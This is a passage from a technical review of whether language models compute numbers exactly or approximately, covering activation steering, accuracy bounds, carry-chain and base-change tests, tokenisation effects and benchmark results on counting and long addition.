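### Moving a value part of the way

The interventions so far remove a value or swap it for another. Moving the activation gradually from one value to another is a more informative test of whether a model treats a quantity as continuous or discrete. If the model stores 4 and 8 as points on a continuous scale, its output might pass through 5, 6 and 7. If it has separate states for 4 and 8, the output might jump directly from 4 to 8.

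The path an activation follows between two values can make a large difference to the output. Suppose a model places the numbers 0 to 10 at equal distances along a half-circle and scores each number by how well its direction matches the activation's. If the activation follows the arc from 0 to 10, the answer passes through every number in between. But the straight line from 0 to 10 runs through the centre of the circle. Before the centre, 0 scores highest; at the centre, all the scores are equal; and after it, 10 scores highest. The output therefore jumps from 0 to 10, even though the encoding is smooth and nothing has been rounded.

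Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such jumps in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations of questions with the same answer. They fitted a curve through these averages and moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Along the straight line, it often skipped the days in between, and near the middle it sometimes shifted to words that weren't days.

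The table shows how far the outputs strayed from those that the model normally produces, added up over the whole path:

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also started from a smooth series of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay closer to the fitted curve than to the straight line in all four tasks. This makes it less likely that the result depends on how they fitted the curve.

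Moving an activation in a straight line can also distort the output without making it jump. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers with a standard deviation of 100. The model learned to predict numbers with roughly the same average and spread as those in the list. Its activations for averages from 300 to 700 lay on a curve. When they moved an activation in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions were far too spread out by the time their average reached 500. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100.

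Even on the right path, a jump in the output may come from the last step alone, because the top answer has to switch at some point, as in Quirke and colleagues' adders. Probabilities can also change quickly when the logits change slowly. If the difference between two logits rises steadily from −10 to +10, the probability of the second answer goes from 10% to 90% in the middle 22% of the path. A flat stretch is also ambiguous. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to a model's activations barely changed its logits. A flat stretch should count as a sign of rounding only if it is longer than those that equally large changes in other directions produce.

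A smooth passage through the values in between is also ambiguous, because a model with a separate state for each day could go from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday if the path visited those states in order. The distinguishing evidence is how the model processes a point between two neighbouring values, which is best measured in a later layer, before the logits. The table compares a network that passes a value along unchanged with one that applies the ReLU ramp described earlier, which is flat near whole numbers and steep in between.

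| Value set in an early layer | Later value without rounding | Later value with the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The later value should come from a regression probe, since a classifier would produce steps by itself. The flat parts also have to be wide enough to cover the usual errors in the network's stored values on ordinary inputs. The ramp completely removes a typical error of 0.1, but only part of a typical error of 0.4.

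Neither steering study ran this test. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activations at layer 28 of 32, and Sarfati and colleagues steered in the last layer, so the model had little or no computation left in which to round the value. Steering a carry or a count in the middle layers, where models appear to compute them, would be more informative.

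## What can accuracy and out-of-distribution tests reveal?

Reading a network's weights or steering its activations requires access that companies rarely give for their best models, but anyone can ask those models questions and study the answers. The usual summary of the answers is accuracy, which can hide whether a model uses an exact algorithm or an approximation, because random tests seldom include the questions on which the two would differ.

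### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a model makes no errors on 3,000 random questions. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds

$$1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. (This bound is one-sided. A two-sided interval replaces the 3 with 3.7.)

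The bound also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. In a random ten-digit addition, a carry starts in the last column if the two digits there add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs. It passes through another column only if the digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A carry therefore starts in the last column and passes through all nine others with a probability of about $0.45 \times 10^{-9}$, or once in 2.2 billion sums, so a random test will practically never include such a sum.

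An adder with a serious fault can still get a perfect score on a test of random sums. If it loses every carry that has to pass through five or more columns, it gets only about one random ten-digit sum in 44,000 wrong, so it has a 93% chance of making no errors on 3,000 sums. There are only 45 ways to choose where a carry starts in a ten-digit sum and how many further columns it passes through, so a test with 100 sums of each kind would need 4,500 questions and would expose the fault.

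Zhou and colleagues tested transformers that added numbers with labelled columns. The models did well on random 50-digit sums whether they wrote the leading digit or the units first, but those that wrote the leading digit first failed on the longest carry chains.

When a task has few possible inputs, such as the 3,481 pairs in addition modulo 59, testing all of them is better than testing a random sample. The addition part of Exoo and colleagues' network gets about two of those pairs wrong, and 3,000 random draws would have an 18% chance of missing both. Testing every sum of two numbers below 1,000 is still practical, since there are only a million. There are about $10^{20}$ sums of two ten-digit numbers, which is too many to test, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

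### Choosing tests that separate the hypotheses

The table lists tests that need only a model's answers, and what each kind of computation should do.

| Test | Approximate mechanism | Exact algorithm | Memorised or heuristic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of errors | near misses, on whatever scale the model uses | no errors, but a faulty step can cause one of any size | depends on which rule fails |
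| Larger values, same input length | accuracy falls gradually | no change | worse where training examples were rare |
| Values near a rounding threshold | most errors occur here | no change | no particular effect |
| Longer carry chains | close to guessing after two columns, then little change | no change | failure on chains longer than those common in training |
| Longer or shorter inputs | gradual drift, unless the tolerance is wide | no change until layers, precision or position codes run out | often sudden failure |
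| Irrelevant tokens added | the answer shifts as more are added | no change | irregular changes |
| Unfamiliar symbols | no change if the model reads them as the same items | no change if the model reads them as the same items | failure where no rule applies |
| Another number base | errors if the number features are tied to base 10 | correct if the procedure can change base, otherwise the base-10 answer | base-10 answers or irregular errors |

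Carry chains give one of the clearest contrasts between a noisy estimate of the carry and an exact rule with limited reach. When two numbers are added and a carry passes through $m$ columns, the carry potential where it arrives is less than $10^{-m}$ above a whole number. A model with a noise level of 0.05, the value Wen and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-4B on sums of three numbers, should get the carry wrong 42 to 50% of the time after two columns, and longer chains would barely raise that rate. A program that looks exactly three columns ahead would get short chains right every time and fail abruptly on longer ones.

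Other rows are less decisive than they look. Near misses and a gradual decline are typical of a noisy estimate, but a model that counts items one at a time can produce both. If it skips one item, its count is one too low. If each step fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance of counting $N$ items correctly is

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

Shan and colleagues apply this formula to models that reason before they count records scattered through a text. With reasoning, one of the Gemma 4 models counted five records correctly in 93.3% of 20,000-token passages, which corresponds to a failure rate of 1.4% per record. At that rate, accuracy would fall smoothly to 76% for twenty records, even though every step was discrete.

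A large error can come from a mostly correct calculation. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. A model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006, which is far too large even though every column was added correctly. Bie and colleagues looked for these misalignments by checking whether the first six digits of a wrong answer matched a shifted sum, which would happen about 0.002% of the time with a random answer. Misalignments and wrong carries in columns whose sums were near the threshold for carrying together explained 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. Gemini and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers, while Claude mostly got carries wrong. The size of an error is therefore more informative when we know which step produced it.

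### Testing a procedure piece by piece

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to count upwards from one number to another, then tested each step separately. In training, the prompt `2 5 >` was always followed by 2, 3, 4 and 5. For testing, they put random numbers after the prompt and recorded what the model predicted at each position. After `2 5 > 9 4 17`, for example, a model that follows the counting procedure should predict 18, because it adds one to the latest number regardless of what came before.

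Zhou and colleagues checked four things: whether the model began with the first number in the prompt, added one to the previous number each time, stopped after the final number, and never stopped earlier. The models began correctly and added one almost perfectly, even on sequences longer than those in training. But models trained on short sequences often failed to stop at the right number in long ones, or stopped too soon. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models' failures on long sequences came mainly from stopping too soon. An accuracy score would show only that the sequence was wrong, not which of these steps had failed.

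The random numbers rule out a model that relies on its position in the sequence or on the numbers forming an unbroken run, but not a memorised list of successors like the one Huang and colleagues found in their counting network. A stricter test would omit one step from the training data, such as the step from 73 to 74. A lookup table would then have no entry for 73, whereas a network that had learned the order of the numbers might still produce 74.

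### Changing the symbols or the base

A model with an abstract counting procedure should count any symbol equally accurately. But when Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini count letters with written steps in strings of 30 to 40 letters, it counted the b's correctly in 70.8% of strings and the a's in only 56.1%. Each figure comes from 1,000 strings, so chance cannot explain the difference. The model may still use the same procedure for both letters but recognise a's less reliably.

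The choice of symbols also affects how well more recent models count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* measures a model's *counting capacity*, the longest string of identical items that it usually counts exactly. One leading model could count 89 letters when they were separated by commas but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 formats for the items, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and format alone accounted for 6%. The choice of symbols can therefore change one model's score severalfold without changing the ranking of models much.

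A similar test for arithmetic is to switch to another number base. In base 9, each column is worth nine times the one to its right, and the digits run from 0 to 8. To add 57 and 36, the model has to start with 7 + 6 = 13, which is one nine and 4, so it writes 4 and carries 1. The next column is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again. The answer is 104, whereas the same digits in base 10 give 93.

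Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 and other models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) and found that accuracy fell when they switched from base 10 to less familiar bases. This suggests that the models relied on what they had learned about base 10, but it doesn't show that they approximated. A model that ignored the instruction and added flawlessly in base 10 would also score poorly, and would consistently answer 93 in the example. It would still get some questions right, since 24% of sums of two-digit numbers, such as 23 + 14 = 37, are written the same way in both bases. The wrong answers are therefore more useful than the score, and a careful test leaves out sums on which the bases agree.

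### Predicting which inputs will fail

An explanation of how a model computes is more convincing if it predicts failures before anyone tests for them. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. They then changed digits and position codes while a model was writing its answer, to find out what the model relied on.

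For numbers written with the leading digit first, the reconstructed procedure is to find the last 0, copy everything before it, write a 1 in its place, and fill the remaining positions with 0s. This correctly turns 1011 into 1100. But if every digit is a 1, there is no 0 to find, and the answer needs an extra digit, since 1111 should become 10000.

The reconstruction correctly predicted 91% of the model's failures. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), a follow-up, reports that the model failed on every number consisting only of 1s, usually because it wrote one 0 too few. Only one of the 524,288 binary numbers with 20 digits is all 1s, so a random test would probably miss the problem.

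Discrete procedures can also produce these failures, so the failures aren't evidence of approximation. Writing binary 1000 instead of 10000 gives 8 instead of 16, but the error comes from a discrete procedure that lacks a special case. Quirke and colleagues' early adders could have failed on long carry chains because their carry was imprecise or because they used a discrete rule that covered too few columns.

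### Results that are easy to misread

A model may fail on longer inputs even if it can count or add correctly, because in many experiments those inputs use position vectors that training never adjusted. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by packing several problems into each training context and shifting them at random, so that every position received some training. Even so, transformers with rotary position codes generalised less well to longer inputs than those with learned absolute codes. One way to check for this problem is to place a short question late in a long context. If the model fails there too, its arithmetic is probably not the cause.

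Tokenisation can have a similar effect. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers had a multiple of three digits, so it could do better on a longer sum than on a slightly shorter one. Its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so the last token of any other number has only one or two digits. Bie and colleagues found the same pattern in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to use three-digit tokens. They did not find it in models that tokenise each digit separately, and imprecise carries alone would not produce it.

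Success on longer inputs can be just as misleading. Suppose a network counts by adding up items with an independent random error of 0.01 per item, and rounds only at the end. After 50 items, the typical error is 0.07. After 150, it is 0.12, and the rounded count is wrong only about once in 22,000 tries. If the network had been trained on up to 50 items, a test on 150 would make it look exact. At 2,500 items, the typical error reaches 0.5 and almost a third of the counts are wrong. Ouellette and colleagues' network had no discrete step, yet it counted perfectly on grids almost 300 times as large as those in training.

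A model may also score high by using a different method than the one the test was designed to measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests counting with sums of up to 300 identical terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right, which the paper attributes to the model converting the repeated addition to multiplication. The model would still need the number of terms, and the score does not show how it obtained it. The paper pairs these questions with control problems that use the same arithmetic but require no counting. If a model passes the control but fails the original, the error comes from counting.

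Two models with the same accuracy can also work differently. Golkar and colleagues' counters were equally accurate on familiar data but relied on different bias tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that their binary networks learned different algorithms at different learning rates. Wrong answers can reveal such differences. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* describes a reseller that offered access to models under various names. Requests to eight Claude names returned identical answers, including the same mistakes, at 197 to 205 of the 210 lengths tested, although the real models have very different counting limits. The operator then confirmed that all eight names led to one model. Matching errors are good evidence that two models are the same, but they do not show how the model counts.

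### How well do leading models count?

The same study measured the counting capacity of 205 language models without tools. The median capacity was 50 identical items, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96. Turning reasoning on did not raise the median capacity, but it made the models produce a median of 224 times as much text.

Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to each model's limit, then typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the length increased by a tenth of that limit. If a random error grew in proportion to the count, the same fall would require a fivefold increase in length. If the error grew with the square of the count, as it roughly does in the marked-region counter, the length would still have to more than double.

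The sudden collapse does not prove that the models count exactly below the limit, because an estimate that gradually drifted from the true count could also cause it. The estimate would round correctly until the drift reached half an item, then be wrong at every greater length. In ordinary data, errors would vary between strings of the same length, which would make the drop less sudden, but here there is only one string of each length for a given symbol and separator. Many of the errors beyond the limit were of only one to five items, which would fit such a drift.

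Other errors do not fit it. Some answers were round numbers unrelated to the true count, and some were off by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit. It made the same mistake in about half of its errors when it had to answer in words, so the problem does not come from writing the final number as digits. However, this model reasons before it answers, and it may have lost the hundred in its reasoning text.

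Reasoning does help when the items differ from one another. In Shan and colleagues' tests with scattered records, it raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across twelve groups of models. Finding the records may be harder than counting them. Without reasoning, the median accuracy for twenty records was 0%, even in short passages. By contrast, *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models counted simple lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is rough.

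### How well do they do long arithmetic?

The table breaks down some of the scores from Mohsenvand's October 2026 comparison of Sketchpad with larger models. All the models shown used reasoning, and each length had 20 problems.

| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) | Replies that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
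| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 93 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 2 of the 20 longest sums right, but the last column shows that 17 of its 18 failures were replies that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Even perfect scores leave the error rate uncertain, since 20 correct answers out of 20 rule out only rates above 14%, and 120 out of 120 rule out only those above 2.5%.

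When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made mistakes, they still gave complete answers, which differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. One wrong carry could explain a single wrong digit, but hundreds of wrong digits more likely mean that the model misaligned the digits, for example by skipping one and shifting everything after it.

Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run code, but it still made errors when it answered without running any or miscopied the result. All the models they tested without code became less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. The prompt asked for only the answer, but some of these models can reason before replying, so the errors may not come from a single pass.

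### What do the scores imply about a single pass?

When a model reasons before answering, its score measures a series of forward passes, with the output rounded to a token after each. If GPT-6.1 Sol worked through its 1,000-digit sums one column at a time, and each column had the same chance of error, 19 correct answers out of 20 would correspond to about one mistake in 20,000 columns. A single pass would then be extremely reliable at adding two digits and a carry. As in modular addition, an approximate calculation could be this reliable, so the score is weak evidence of whether the step is exact.

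Longer tasks done in one pass reveal more. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* used linear probes to estimate the count from the layers of six open models that answered immediately. In early layers, the estimate, rounded to a whole number, was right 69 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points. Beyond the counting limit, the early-layer estimate still rose with the true count, but the last-layer estimate fell.

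Shifting this count signal in the middle layers, across all the items, changed the answer in three of the six models. Increasing the signal by one item moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 on average. If the model used the signal as a whole number, the answer should have moved by 1. The smaller shift suggests either that the count is graded or that it is also stored elsewhere.

When other symbols were mixed in with the items, the models' immediate answers were right only 10 to 48% of the time, even for counts far below their usual limits. In all six models, the probe came within one of the true count more often than the model gave the exact answer. This suggests that a single pass often contains a good estimate of the count, but the model fails to turn that estimate into the right number.
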